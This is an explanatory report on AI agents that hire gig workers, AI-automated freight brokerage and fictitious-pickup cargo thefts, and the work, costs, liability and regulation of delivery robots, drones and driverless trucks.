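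Human review is the fairest of these arrangements, but it is hard to afford on small jobs. The Russian market charges the person posting the task a 20% fee, which is $5 on a $25 task. At $30 an hour, that would pay a reviewer for ten minutes and leave nothing for running the site. The reviewer would also have to rely on the same photograph as the agent, without having been to Buffalo.

Mechanical Turk had a similar problem for years because requesters could reject work without paying for it. Researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman built Turkopticon, a separate site where workers could warn each other about bad requesters. Such warnings help when employers return under the same name, but they may not help on RentAHuman, where Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

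### Who is hiring, and what for

Workers on RentAHuman had almost no way to tell whether a person or a program had hired them. The site's records listed the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through programmatic channels. According to iProfesional, the site still relied in October on what users declared about themselves to identify them.

For a worker who hasn't been paid, the more important question is which person or company is behind the account. The rules that govern a car dealer's chatbot apply here too, and they generally attribute what a program agrees to the person or company that uses it. JURIST's commentator argues that the law has yet to say who the other party to the contract is when an agent does the hiring, but that is too pessimistic for most cases. The practical difficulty is finding that person or company, possibly in another country, over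 a $25 fee. The worker doesn't know the poster's name, though whoever processed the poster's card probably does.

It is also hard for workers to know what an errand is for. The person who walked in circles in Porto had no explanation, and probably did no harm. But the JURIST commentary describes how someone could work out a stranger's daily routine by giving different workers small errands that each seem innocent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper on agents that hire people, describes a chain of delegation from the user to the agent to the worker, and calls RentAHuman's operation and funding opaque. The worker can ask the agent about an errand's purpose, but the agent may not have been told the truth.

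If the phone in the parcel was bought with a stolen card, the post office's identification record links the parcel to the worker, who was paid $40 for the errand. A cautious worker would refuse any parcel that isn't addressed to someone they can identify and contact, but that would also rule out many honest errands.

RentAHuman could easily reduce part of this uncertainty. Its server already records whether each task came through a browser, the REST API or MCP, and Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing this to workers. They also propose that once people have applied for a task, the poster should have to pay or formally reject them before closing it. An unpaid worker would have somebody to pursue only if the site also checked the poster's legal name before publishing the task.

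## Booking freight by AI and releasing the cargo to a truck

A truck driver can steal $400,000 worth of lobster, far more than the phone a stranger might take when collecting a parcel for $40. The company that booked the truck may be hundreds of miles away and has probably never met the driver. Freight companies have long managed this risk with phone calls and paperwork, and the largest now leave much of both to AI agents.

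Suppose a factory near Nashville sells 20 pallets of floor tiles to a retailer with a warehouse in Chicago. The factory is the shipper and the retailer's warehouse is the receiver. The factory has no trucks, so it uses a freight broker, a company that finds trucks for other people's goods. The broker hires a trucking company, called the carrier, which sends a driver. If the tiles are in storage, another company's staff may load them. Nearly 28,000 brokers arrange about a third of all freight in the United States, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026).

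### From rate request to invoice

The factory emails the broker for a price, and the broker quotes, say, $1,500. When the factory accepts, the broker enters the order and reserves a time at each dock. It advertises the load on an online board, bargains with the carriers that respond, and settles with one at $1,280. It checks that this carrier has insurance and federal permission to operate, then sends a rate confirmation, which is the contract for that one load, and a pickup number for the driver to give at the dock. While the truck is on the road, the broker makes "check calls" to find out where it is. After delivery, the carrier sends an invoice with proof that the tiles arrived. The broker checks both against the rate confirmation, pays the carrier, bills the factory and keeps $220.

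Booking freight and releasing cargo consist almost entirely of emails, calls and forms. C.H. Robinson, the largest American broker, manages 37 million shipments a year. According to the company's slide deck *LeanAI* (2026), its agents answer a price request in 32 seconds and enter an emailed order into its system in 90. In Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026), chief executive Dave Bozeman says that AI now answers every quote request. Employees used to answer about 60% of them and could take 20 minutes.

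J.B. Hunt, a large carrier and broker, reports that its 50 AI agents produced 2 million quotes in 2025. It also automated 60% of check calls to outside carriers, 73% of order acceptances and 80% of paper invoice payments. RXO, another big broker, automated more than 500,000 phone calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to FreightWaves' *RXO's tech turnaround*, though its chief strategy officer described these as "very early days".

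All of these figures come from the companies themselves. McKinsey's *Code and cargo* gives the same numbers as J.B. Hunt for a company it doesn't name, so it probably isn't a second source. The figures also measure how much work the agents do, which is easier to count than how well they do it. Shippers can ignore a quote, so the 2 million quotes may have led to far fewer loads.

The best attempt to measure results is C.H. Robinson's (2026) analysis of truckload shipments between January 2024 and January 2026. It found that when AI handled the order and the appointments, carriers' on-time pickups improved by 7% on average and freight got moving 11% faster. These are correlations, and the agents' shipments would have done better anyway if the agents got the routine orders and employees got the awkward ones.

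Rate bargaining is harder to assess. FleetOwner's *Automation reshapes for-hire trucking* describes bots that carriers use to search websites for loads and submit prices calculated by an algorithm. It also describes AI agents that deal with a shipper before handing the conversation to an employee. The large brokers' figures cover the number of quotes and calls, but not how often an agent reached a price without help or whether the price was good.

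The software's dependence on people is clearest in check calls, where someone at the carrier has to know what happened at the dock and report it truthfully. In January, C.H. Robinson (2026) announced agents that check on missed pickups in less-than-truckload freight, where one truck carries several shippers' goods. The agents handle 95% of these checks and save more than 350 hours of work a day. In the company's example, an agent phones a carrier to ask whether it collected a shipment the day before. The carrier may say that it collected the goods at 12:03 or that they weren't ready. Software then works out what to do next, and employees handle the exceptions.

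### At the dock

When a driver backs up to the dock in Nashville and gives a pickup number, a warehouse worker has to decide whether this is the driver and truck that the broker booked, often while other trucks wait. The number is weak evidence because anyone who has it can use it. A driving licence may show who the driver is, but not which carrier sent him. The truck should have the carrier's name and federal registration number on its side, but anyone can have a sign made with those details.

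The worker and the driver then count the pallets, look for crushed boxes and sign the bill of lading. This document names the sender and the receiver, describes the goods and gives their quantity. The driver's signature makes it the carrier's receipt for the tiles, and it usually contains or refers to the terms of carriage. Some bills of lading, especially in sea trade, also give their holder a right to the goods, so banks will pay against them, but the usual trucking bill only names a receiver.

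A receipt is reliable evidence only of what the driver could see. He can count wrapped pallets but can't see a cracked tile in the middle of one. If the factory loads and closes the trailer before he arrives, he can't count the pallets either. The bill of lading will then usually be marked "shipper's load and count", and the factory will need other evidence of how many pallets it loaded.

Someone then puts a seal on the trailer doors, a numbered strip or bolt that has to be cut to open them, and writes its number on the bill. If the receiver in Chicago finds the same seal intact, probably nobody has opened the doors since Nashville. The seal helps against a thief who takes two pallets at a truck stop, but it doesn't stop a driver from stealing the whole trailer.

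In Chicago, the receiver's staff check the seal, count the pallets again and note any problems, known as exceptions, before they sign. They might write "18 of 20 received" or "one pallet crushed". The signed copy is the proof of delivery, and the driver typically photographs it and sends it in so that the carrier can get paid. A receiver who signs without noting exceptions can still claim for hidden damage later, but will have to show that the damage didn't happen in its own warehouse. Signing for the pallets doesn't normally count as acceptance of the goods under sales law.

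Software that matches invoices can check the load number and the price, and current models can also read a handwritten note such as "one pallet crushed" on the delivery document and hold the payment. But if the receiver's staff sign in a hurry without checking the cargo, the document will show no damage and the software will pay.

### Lobster in Taunton, crab in Worcester

On 12 December 2025, a truck left the Lineage Logistics cold store in Taunton, Massachusetts, with $400,000 worth of lobster meat for Costco stores in Illinois and Minnesota, but the lobster never arrived. Dylan Rexing, whose Indiana brokerage had arranged the pickup, said the carrier it hired had impersonated a real one by spoofing an email address and changing the name on the side of the truck, according to Fortune (2025). The thieves also had a fake commercial driving licence and forged papers, according to Portland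 Press Herald's *Authorities investigating theft of $400K worth of lobster* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the brokerage lost track of the truck about an hour after the pickup, when its GPS monitor shut off. Ten days before the lobster theft, a load of crab had disappeared after leaving the same warehouse.

At the end of December, the FBI and local police had not revealed how the theft worked, according to Insurance Journal's *Freight Broker Says $400K in Lobster Meat Stolen in Fictitious Pickup* (2025). A separate seafood theft in the same state is much better documented, in an FBI agent's *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint* (Retalic, 2026). The affidavit contains allegations against one driver that a court had not yet tested.

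A trucking and warehousing company advertised a load of frozen snow crab, worth about $325,000, to be taken from a warehouse in Worcester to Florida. On 14 July 2025, a caller who claimed to represent an Illinois carrier asked for the job. The company took the sensible precaution of emailing its forms to the address that the carrier had registered with the federal government, but thieves had already hacked that mailbox, and the forms came back filled in.

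The next morning the driver arrived at the warehouse in a red truck without the carrier's logo. An accomplice, writing from the carrier's mailbox, asked for the pickup number. The company first asked for a picture of the truck and a phone number it could track. It received pictures of a grey truck with the carrier's name on it, and a phone number that the tracking map placed at the warehouse. The company sent the pickup number, and the accomplice passed it to the driver.

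| Check | What the thieves provided | What would have exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Registered email address | Replies from the carrier's hacked mailbox | A call to the carrier's main number |
| Picture of the truck | Pictures of a different truck | Asking the warehouse what colour the truck was |
| Phone tracking | A number other than the one the driver gave the warehouse | Comparing the two numbers |
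| Identity card | The driver's own card | Asking the carrier whether he worked for it |
| Pickup number | The real number, sent on by text message | Nothing at the dock, because the number was right |

The company was fairly careful, but every answer it relied on came from the people it was checking. The warehouse had independent evidence, including camera footage of the red truck, but it didn't know that the company was expecting a grey one. A day later, the tracking stopped and a company employee phoned the carrier's main number. The carrier's staff said that someone had hacked their system and that they had never booked the load.

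The affidavit describes two other thefts, of blueberries and perfume, by the same method. The driver allegedly texted a prospective buyer a copy of the warehouse's bill of lading for the perfume. The bill was accurate as a receipt, since he had collected the perfume, but the fraud concerned whom he had collected it for.

### What thieves take

CargoNet, a theft-tracking service owned by the data company Verisk, recorded 3,594 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2025, almost the same number as the year before. Estimated losses rose by 60% to nearly $725 million, according to Verisk (2026). Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports losses of $718.9 million from only 2,072 incidents in the first nine months of 2026. Thieves now steal less often but choose more valuable loads, especially electronics and data-centre equipment. True losses are probably higher, since companies don't report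 every theft.

Fictitious pickups, in which criminals trick someone into releasing a shipment, made up 25% of cargo theft incidents in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). Their share rose because other thefts became much rarer. Total incidents fell by a third, from about 816 to 547, while fictitious pickups fell only slightly, from roughly 147 to 137.

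### Whether AI makes these thefts easier

The main reason to think that AI booking helps thieves, according to FleetOwner, is that a broker that hands out loads without slow human conversations has fewer chances to notice something suspicious. An experienced employee might wonder why someone calling for an Illinois carrier doesn't know its usual routes. An agent that treats a reply from the registered address as proof of identity would have handed the Worcester crab to thieves in seconds, and could repeat the mistake on every load it booked that day.

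Price bargaining adds a problem similar to Akerlof's. An honest carrier has to cover fuel and wages, so it won't take the tiles to Chicago below a certain rate, while a thief can agree to any rate because they don't intend to make the trip. An agent told to find the cheapest truck will therefore tend to favour thieves unless it checks identity first and treats an unusually low bid as a warning.

Some companies sell AI as a defence against freight fraud. WireBee's agents answer the calls that come in when a broker advertises a load, check each caller against carrier databases and look for faked phone numbers. In FreightWaves' *Securing the voice layer*, the company claims that its software filters out up to 70% of calls and that early customers have reported no successful fraud. The filtered calls include carriers that simply didn't qualify, and the fraud claim means little without the number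 of customers and loads. WireBee also says its software blocked one impostor more than ten times at one broker, but the same impostor stole a load through a different broker.

CloneOps, a competitor, wants carriers to register the voices of the people allowed to book for them. This would stop many impostors, but it will be awkward for honest carriers that use an AI agent to make their calls. CloneOps founder David Bell says in *AI built by the people who know freight*, a sponsored FreightWaves article, that the driver is usually real and that there is "probably never a fake carrier putting fake signs on a truck". Rexing's account of the lobster theft contradicts Bell's claim about signs. His claim about drivers fits Worcester, where the driver showed his own identity card, but a real driver can still be working for thieves.

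The most promising use of AI here may be a routine phone call to the carrier before every pickup. C.H. Robinson's agents already phone carriers about missed pickups. An agent could just as easily call the carrier's main number to confirm that it booked the load and get the driver's name and licence plate. It could then send those details to the warehouse, with an instruction not to release the cargo if they don't match. In Worcester that call would have saved $325,000 worth of crab. A person with 50 loads to book may skip the call, but an agent can make it every time for very little money.

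That check has limits. Criminals have bought reputable carriers and stolen loads in their names, and as the new owners they would confirm the booking. Thieves can also misdirect a shipment after it has been given to a legitimate carrier, and CargoNet expected more of these schemes in 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). If a criminal with access to a broker's email account sends the driver a new delivery address, checks at the dock won't prevent the theft, because the driver is genuine. Verisk warns that such a change gets around controls that focus only on choosing the carrier. A broker's agents therefore need to treat a new address as seriously as a new booking, and confirm it with the shipper through a separate channel.

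AI probably widens the gap between booking and release when a broker uses it only to book faster, and narrows it when the broker also uses it to check with someone independent. The national figures are inconclusive. Incidents fell by a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, while brokers were automating quickly, which is weak evidence that automation isn't causing a general disaster. But losses rose by 39%, and no broker appears to have published separate theft rates for loads booked by software and by people.

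### Who pays for a lost load

If a genuine carrier loses the tiles, the Carmack Amendment makes the claim fairly simple. This 1906 law was written for railways and now also covers interstate trucking. The shipper has to show that the carrier received the goods in good condition, that they arrived damaged or not at all, and what the loss was worth, but it doesn't have to prove that the carrier was careless. The signed bill of lading is usually its first evidence, though for a sealed trailer it will need more, such as a record of the loading.

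The carrier then has to pay unless it can show that it wasn't negligent and that the loss came from one of five causes: an act of God, an act of war, an order by a public authority, a mistake by the shipper, or the nature of the goods themselves, as when fruit rots. Ordinary theft isn't one of them. The two sides can agree in writing to limit the carrier's liability, for instance to a few dollars per pound, so the terms matter more for goods that are worth a lot per pound, such as lobster.

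Carmack helps much less when a thief has impersonated a carrier. The real carrier can answer that it never received the goods, and the thief is liable but hard to find. Carmack doesn't cover brokers that only arrange transport. A warehouse is generally liable for releasing goods to someone with no right to them, but in Worcester it could point out that the driver had the correct number, which the company arranging the transport had issued. The loss will often fall on the owner of the goods or its insurer, and some policies exclude goods voluntarily handed over to a fraudster.

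If someone posing as the carrier takes the cargo, the buyer and seller may disagree about which of them bears the loss. Even if their contract passes the risk to the buyer when the seller hands the goods to the carrier, the buyer would have a good argument that handing them to an impostor doesn't count.

### The broker's duty to choose with care

The owner might instead sue the broker for hiring a thief. For years, a 1994 federal law was an obstacle, because it stops states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes and services of carriers and brokers. The law exempts states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". In *Aspen v. Landstar* (2023), a broker had handed a load to a thief posing as one of its registered carriers, and the cargo's insurer sued. Barnes & Thornburg explain that the appeals court dismissed the negligence claim, reasoning that brokers don't own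 or operate trucks, so their choice of carrier falls outside the exception.

On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in a case brought by Shawn Montgomery, who lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer in Illinois. C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's carrier, and Montgomery argued that the carrier's poor federal safety rating should have deterred the company from hiring it. According to Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*, the Court assumed, without deciding, that the 1994 law would otherwise block his claim, but held that the safety exception allowed it to proceed. The claim would require a broker to "exercise ordinary care in selecting a carrier", as quoted by the American Law Institute, and it concerned motor vehicles because trucks would move the goods.

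In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court. Montgomery can pursue the claim, but nobody has yet found that C.H. Robinson was careless. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, called the case close. They stressed that reasonable vetting and the need to prove that a bad choice caused the harm both limit a broker's liability, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Supreme Court Unanimously Holds Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Freight Brokers Survive FAAAA Preemption* (2026).

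The decision may not help the owner of stolen lobster. Only negligent-hiring claims related to safety survive, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), and a theft by fraud doesn't necessarily endanger anyone on the road. The owner could argue that safety includes the safety of property, and that *Aspen* has lost its main support. Until lower courts decide the question, a shipper is better off with a contract in which the broker promises to pay if it hires an impostor, since the 1994 law generally leaves contractual promises enforceable.

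This all applies whether an employee or a program picks the carrier. A broker can't blame its software any more than BMW Toronto could blame its chatbot, and a court will ask whether the broker took ordinary care in how it set the software up, what data it supplied and when it required a person to look. Automation mostly changes the evidence. Crowell & Moring advise brokers to set a reasonable selection policy and document their vetting. Software can document the vetting automatically, whereas an employee who chose a carrier over the phone may remember nothing two years later. But if the records show that the program had a carrier's poor safety rating and still chose that carrier because it was $60 cheaper, they will be the injured person's strongest evidence. They may also show that the broker applied the same rule to thousands of other loads.

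Easier checks could also raise the standard of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable after two coal barges sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and the court rejected the excuse that most other tug owners hadn't fitted them either. A broker whose software can look up a carrier's safety record in a second will have an even weaker excuse for not checking it.

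## Delivery by robot and drone

The thieves in Worcester needed an accomplice in the truck, so a self-driving machine would make that kind of theft harder. It would also save the courier's time, usually the largest cost of delivering a meal or parcel to someone's home. Several companies now run such machines commercially. With most of them, a worker loads the goods and the customer comes out to collect them.

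### What machines deliver, and where

The delivery totals in this table come from the companies, and the limits are approximate.

| Machine | Where it works | Total so far | Load and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship pavement robot | Towns and cities in Europe and the US | Over 9 million deliveries by October 2025 | 10 kg, up to 6 km |
| Serve pavement robot | Los Angeles, Chicago, Miami and other US cities | No recent total | 20 kg, a few kilometres |
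| Wing drone | Dallas, Charlotte and other US cities; Australia | Over 750,000 deliveries by January 2026 | 1.1 kg, or 2.3 kg for a larger model; 10 km |
| Zipline drone | Rwanda, Ghana and other African countries; Dallas and Arkansas | Over 2 million deliveries by January 2026 | 3.6 kg and 16 km for home delivery |
| Amazon drone | Parts of Arizona, Texas and other states | No recent total | 2.3 kg, 12 km |
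| Waymo driverless car, for DoorDash | Phoenix | No public total | What fits in the boot |
| Aurora driverless truck | Motorway routes in Texas and the Southwest | 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 | A full trailer, hundreds of miles |

Regulators license these services but don't audit their delivery totals, so a company's accounts are often a better check on those totals. Serve had about 2,000 robots at the end of 2025. *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that 500 robots were working in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods by August 2026. *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (Sanders, 2026) puts Serve's third-quarter revenue at $2.83 million. If the fleet is still about the same size, that is roughly $15 per robot per day, including revenue from advertising and hospital robots. Most of the robots must be making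 only a few deliveries a day.

Starship has made far more deliveries, many of them on college campuses. In June it decided to leave more than 60 American campuses and move the 1,200 robots there to cities, according to King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Starship Technologies (2026) describes this as a shift towards grocery chains and hot food. Campuses are among the easiest places for delivery robots because they have wide paths, little traffic and thousands of customers close together. The move may mean that the robots are ready for harder streets, but it also suggests that the campuses weren't profitable enough.

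Driverless cars carry few orders so far. In October 2025, Waymo and DoorDash announced a service in Phoenix in which the customer walks to the car and opens the boot with an app. DoorDash is also testing its own small vehicle, Dot, which can use roads and pavements.

Aurora's 440,000 miles, cited in Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), are about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year, and an observer rode in the cab for much of that distance. The company plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Its rival Kodiak hopes to start driverless long-haul trips by then. In September, Kodiak had finished 93% of its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). In Germany, the supermarket chain Lidl uses an Einride truck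 with no cab, according to Disrupts' *Einride and Lidl deploy first cab-less Level 4 truck on German roads*.

Self-driving trucks replace the driver on the long, repetitive middle of the journey. At each end, employees still inspect and fuel the truck and hitch the trailer. A local driver may then take the trailer to the customer's dock.

### A robot delivery, minute by minute

Starship has delivered in Milton Keynes, England, since 2018. Suppose a woman there orders groceries from a shop 1.4 km away.

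At 18:00 a shop worker receives the order, picks milk, bread and eggs from the shelves, and packs them. At 18:08 the worker puts the bag in a robot outside and closes the lid, which locks. Nobody checks the order again until the customer does, so if the worker has loaded a neighbour's bag by mistake, the robot will take it to the wrong house.

Wheeled delivery robots travel at roughly 7 km/h, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that reviewed what robots could do in 2026. At that speed, the trip should take 12 minutes, plus any waiting. The robot follows a stored map and steers around people and bins. If a van blocks the pavement, a remote operator can look through the robot's cameras and guide it past. Epoch AI considers these robots reliable but notes that they occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road.

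On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot delivering for the Estonian company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals for pedestrians and vehicles. A remote operator offers little protection against this sort of error if the robot requests help only when its software registers uncertainty, because the software can mistake red for green without registering any.

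The robot in Milton Keynes waits a minute at the traffic lights and arrives at 18:21. The customer gets an alert on her phone, walks to the kerb, unlocks the lid with the app and takes out the bag. By 18:24 the robot is on its way back, and it reaches the shop at about 18:37. The delivery takes the robot half an hour, so it can make about two an hour when the shop is busy.

A drone is faster than a delivery robot but carries fewer groceries. For a typical Wing delivery, a worker packs a light box and attaches it to a line hanging from the drone. The drone flies at around 100 km/h, hovers a few metres above the customer's garden, lowers the box and releases it. A 5 km flight takes about three minutes. The smaller Wing model can carry little more than a litre of milk. Zipline also lowers its deliveries on a line, while Amazon's drone drops the package from about four metres, which makes it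 poorly suited to fragile goods such as eggs.

### The person behind the robot

How much labour a robot saves depends largely on how many robots one remote operator can supervise. Suppose an operator costs £15 an hour and each robot makes two deliveries in that time. With one operator per robot, supervision adds £7.50 to each delivery, which is more than many couriers earn for one. With ten robots per operator it adds 75p, and with fifty it adds 15p. *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that Starship says it is close to getting the cost of a delivery below £1. If that figure includes supervision, each operator would have to supervise well over ten robots, since maintenance, batteries and the robot itself also cost money.

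Neither Starship nor Serve appears to publish a current ratio of remote staff to robots. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The assistants respond to requests from the cars' software and don't normally steer. Having too few staff can be dangerous. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a former manager in Tesla's self-driving programme alleges in a lawsuit that Tesla's Houston robotaxi operation was severely understaffed. A court hasn't yet tested the claim.

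At the other extreme, Tau Robotics launched a cleaning service in San Francisco in July 2026, according to *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (ABC News, 2026). Its humanoid robots arrive by minivan, usually two at a time, and a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). The operators wear virtual-reality goggles that show them the view from the robot's cameras. For jobs such as making a bed, the operator goes through the motions and the robot copies them.

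A customer who sees a robot wiping the fridge could easily overestimate what its software can do. Tau co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the company's robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, fellow co-founder Alexander Koch says that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that people mostly direct this. These statements can both be true if the software does the vacuuming after an operator chooses the spot.

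The price is also a poor guide to what the work costs. Tau now charges $60 for a weekly visit by two robots. If a visit lasts an hour, that leaves $30 per robot to pay for an operator, a share of the van and wear on a machine that cost $50,000 to make. PYMNTS suggests in *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* that the real product is the footage, which Tau can use to train its AI and keeps indefinitely unless a customer requests its deletion.

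Remote operation can be useful even when it saves no labour, because the operator can live far away and doesn't have to travel to the job. But a buyer whose agent sends a remotely operated robot to collect a parcel still relies on a stranger, much as if the agent had hired someone on RentAHuman. Unlike a person hired there, the operator works for the robot's owner, which has assets the buyer can claim if the parcel disappears.

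### From the kerb to the door

Robots need less precision to move along a street than to handle objects. Epoch AI points out that a robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. An error of that size also matters for the door handles, entry keypads and lift buttons in a block of flats, which vary from one building to the next.

Small error rates at each step can make a whole delivery unreliable. Suppose a robot has to get through the street door, call the lift, get out at the right floor and find the flat. If each step independently works 95% of the time, all four work only 81% of the time, and almost one customer in five would have to fetch the parcel themselves. At 99% per step, the whole trip works 96% of the time.

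Laboratory results still fall well short of that for the harder steps. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door with a key at about a fifth of human speed. Epoch AI puts the average success rate at around 52% across the set of difficult tasks that included this one, and found no evidence that the robot could open other locks. Other research robots have opened doors and used lifts, also at a fifth of human speed or less.

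Reports of field tests rarely include a success rate. In 2025, the Swiss company Rivr and the parcel carrier Veho tested a stair-climbing robot on wheeled legs in Austin, Texas, with an employee walking beside it. Just Eat has used four-legged robots in the UK. *Robot delivery dog dumps hot steaming packages on your doorstep* (Borrás, 2026) describes a newer one, the R-dog, which is supposed to carry parcels to the doorstep. None of these companies seems to have published how often its robots get from the street to a customer's door without help.

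Tau's robots, which have a remote operator at all times, can't walk upstairs on their own. On MIT Technology Review's first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote controller's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, which suggests it might break fragile deliveries such as wine glasses.

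Robots can move between floors in some buildings. Aethon's robots make deliveries in hospitals, and self-driving wheelchairs take passengers up in the lifts at Tokyo's Narita Airport. Narita's lifts are connected to the wheelchairs' software, so the wheelchairs don't have to press buttons. A hospital can afford such a connection because its robots make the same trips hundreds of times a day, but the owner of a block of 12 flats has much less reason to pay for one.

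Weight is a simpler obstacle. The cargo bicycle from Buffalo weighs 30 kg, which is too much for any of the pavement robots or drones in the table. 1X's household humanoid, Neo, can carry about 25 kg, but a person controlled it remotely for every task when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). For now, delivering a bicycle or a sofa takes someone strong, and often two people.

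### Codes, signatures and age checks

A delivery robot's locked lid can do much of what a signature does. Only someone with access to the customer's account can open it, and the robot records when and where that happened. This is better proof of delivery than a signature on a courier's phone or a photo of a parcel on a step, since anyone could have taken the parcel a minute later. A drone that leaves a box on the lawn provides no such proof, because it doesn't record who picks the box up. The lid's record can't show whether the bag held the right groceries or whether the eggs were broken.

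Age checks are more difficult. An app can compare a customer's identity document with a live picture of their face before it unlocks a robot carrying beer, but this only checks the person holding the phone. A courier might also notice that the customer is collecting the beer for teenagers nearby, or is already too drunk to be sold more, which the law in many places requires sellers to consider. A remote operator could watch the handover on camera and refuse to unlock the lid, but this would still take half a minute of a person's time per delivery.

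### Rules that require people

The ordinary US rule for small commercial drones requires a pilot or observer to keep the drone in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this for jobs such as inspecting pipelines, but not for carrying other people's goods for money. Delivery companies that want to fly drones out of sight therefore have to be certified as air carriers, as a small airline is, and negotiate exemptions one by one. Wing, Zipline and Amazon have done this. According to *DoorDash Air unveils a drone delivery system* (Popa, 2026), DoorDash unveiled its own drone in September 2026 but can't yet fly it out of sight.

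In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make such flights routine. A company with a permit could run up to 100 delivery drones at a time, each weighing up to 55 pounds with its load, and a company with a certificate could run a larger fleet. Companies would need a supervisor to take responsibility for operations and staff to oversee the flights, but not a licensed pilot for each drone. This would reduce the labor cost of each delivery, as having fewer operators per robot does.

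Congress told the FAA to finish its Part 108 drone rule by 7 December 2026. The text has been under White House review since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), and the agency missed the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The proposal is disputed partly because it would sometimes require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones, and many private pilots fly such aircraft. Industry officials expect the rule to be only a starting point for large-scale commerce, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

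Elsewhere, operators lack local permission. Manna flew 300,000 orders over Dublin and Cork, then paused because Ireland had no settled policy, Popa reports. Hunt (2026) reports in *Starship Technologies May Expand Milton Keynes Delivery Robot Service Nationwide* that new laws in Britain could open pavements nationwide to robots like Starship's. Even where robots are allowed, the public may not welcome them. People in Sheffield damaged Starship robots during a trial, which the company says ended on schedule, according to iXBT.com.

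One obstacle for driverless trucks was a US rule that requires the driver of a stopped truck to place warning triangles on the road. In October 2025 the federal regulator let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead. California issued its first permits to test driverless trucks in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules that allow them, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

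### Who pays for a collision or a missing parcel

The injured bus passengers in Tallinn may still be able to claim against Starship, although they had no contract with it. A company that operates a machine in public is generally liable for harm caused by its carelessness, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. US states that have laws on pavement robots often require insurance as well. Florida, where Serve operates in Miami, requires at least $100,000 of liability cover, which would cover little of the cost if nine people were seriously hurt.

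In the Tallinn dispute, the bus company claimed that the robot had left the scene before the police arrived. Starship answered that its data showed the robot had moved to a safe spot by the road and stayed there for several minutes. The data may well be accurate, but Starship collected it and is also the company facing the accusation. An investigator would want the original recordings, and the bus's cameras may be the best independent check.

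A missing bag of groceries is simpler because, in Britain and the EU, a trader generally bears the risk until the consumer has physical possession of the goods. If someone breaks into the robot on the way, the shop has to replace the groceries or refund the customer, and it can then try to recover the money from Starship under their contract. Drone deliveries are less clear because a box left on the lawn is arguably not yet in the customer's possession, unless she agreed that leaving it there would count.

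Who is liable for cargo lost from a driverless truck depends on the business model. Under Aurora's current service, Aurora holds the operating licence, controls the trucks and pays for insurance, so it is the carrier and would normally be liable. From 2027, it plans to move customers to a subscription in which they buy and manage the trucks themselves. The trucking company would then be the carrier, and if Aurora's software caused a loss, the company would have to recover the money from Aurora.

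### How soon the limits could fall

Optimists about automated delivery have a good case. Zipline took about eight years to make its first million deliveries and less than two to make its second. Wing's total more than doubled between early 2024 and January 2026. Robots increasingly run on large pretrained models, and Epoch AI reports that some can now tidy bedrooms and fold laundry in homes they have never seen. The same approach may work for doors and lifts. Tau's operators also produce training data every hour they spend in goggles, and Koch expects to phase them out in 2028 or 2029. Production is also growing. The firm that fits out Aurora's trucks aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

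The companies' forecasts have had mixed results since 2024. Aurora planned to start driverless deliveries in 2024 but began in spring 2025, and within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck manufacturer's request. It launched a second generation of trucks in July 2026. Nuro, which had built small driverless vehicles to deliver groceries and pizza, gave up that business in 2024 to license its software. Amazon halted its drone flights for about two months in early 2025 after crashes in testing, and that October two of its drones hit a crane in Arizona.

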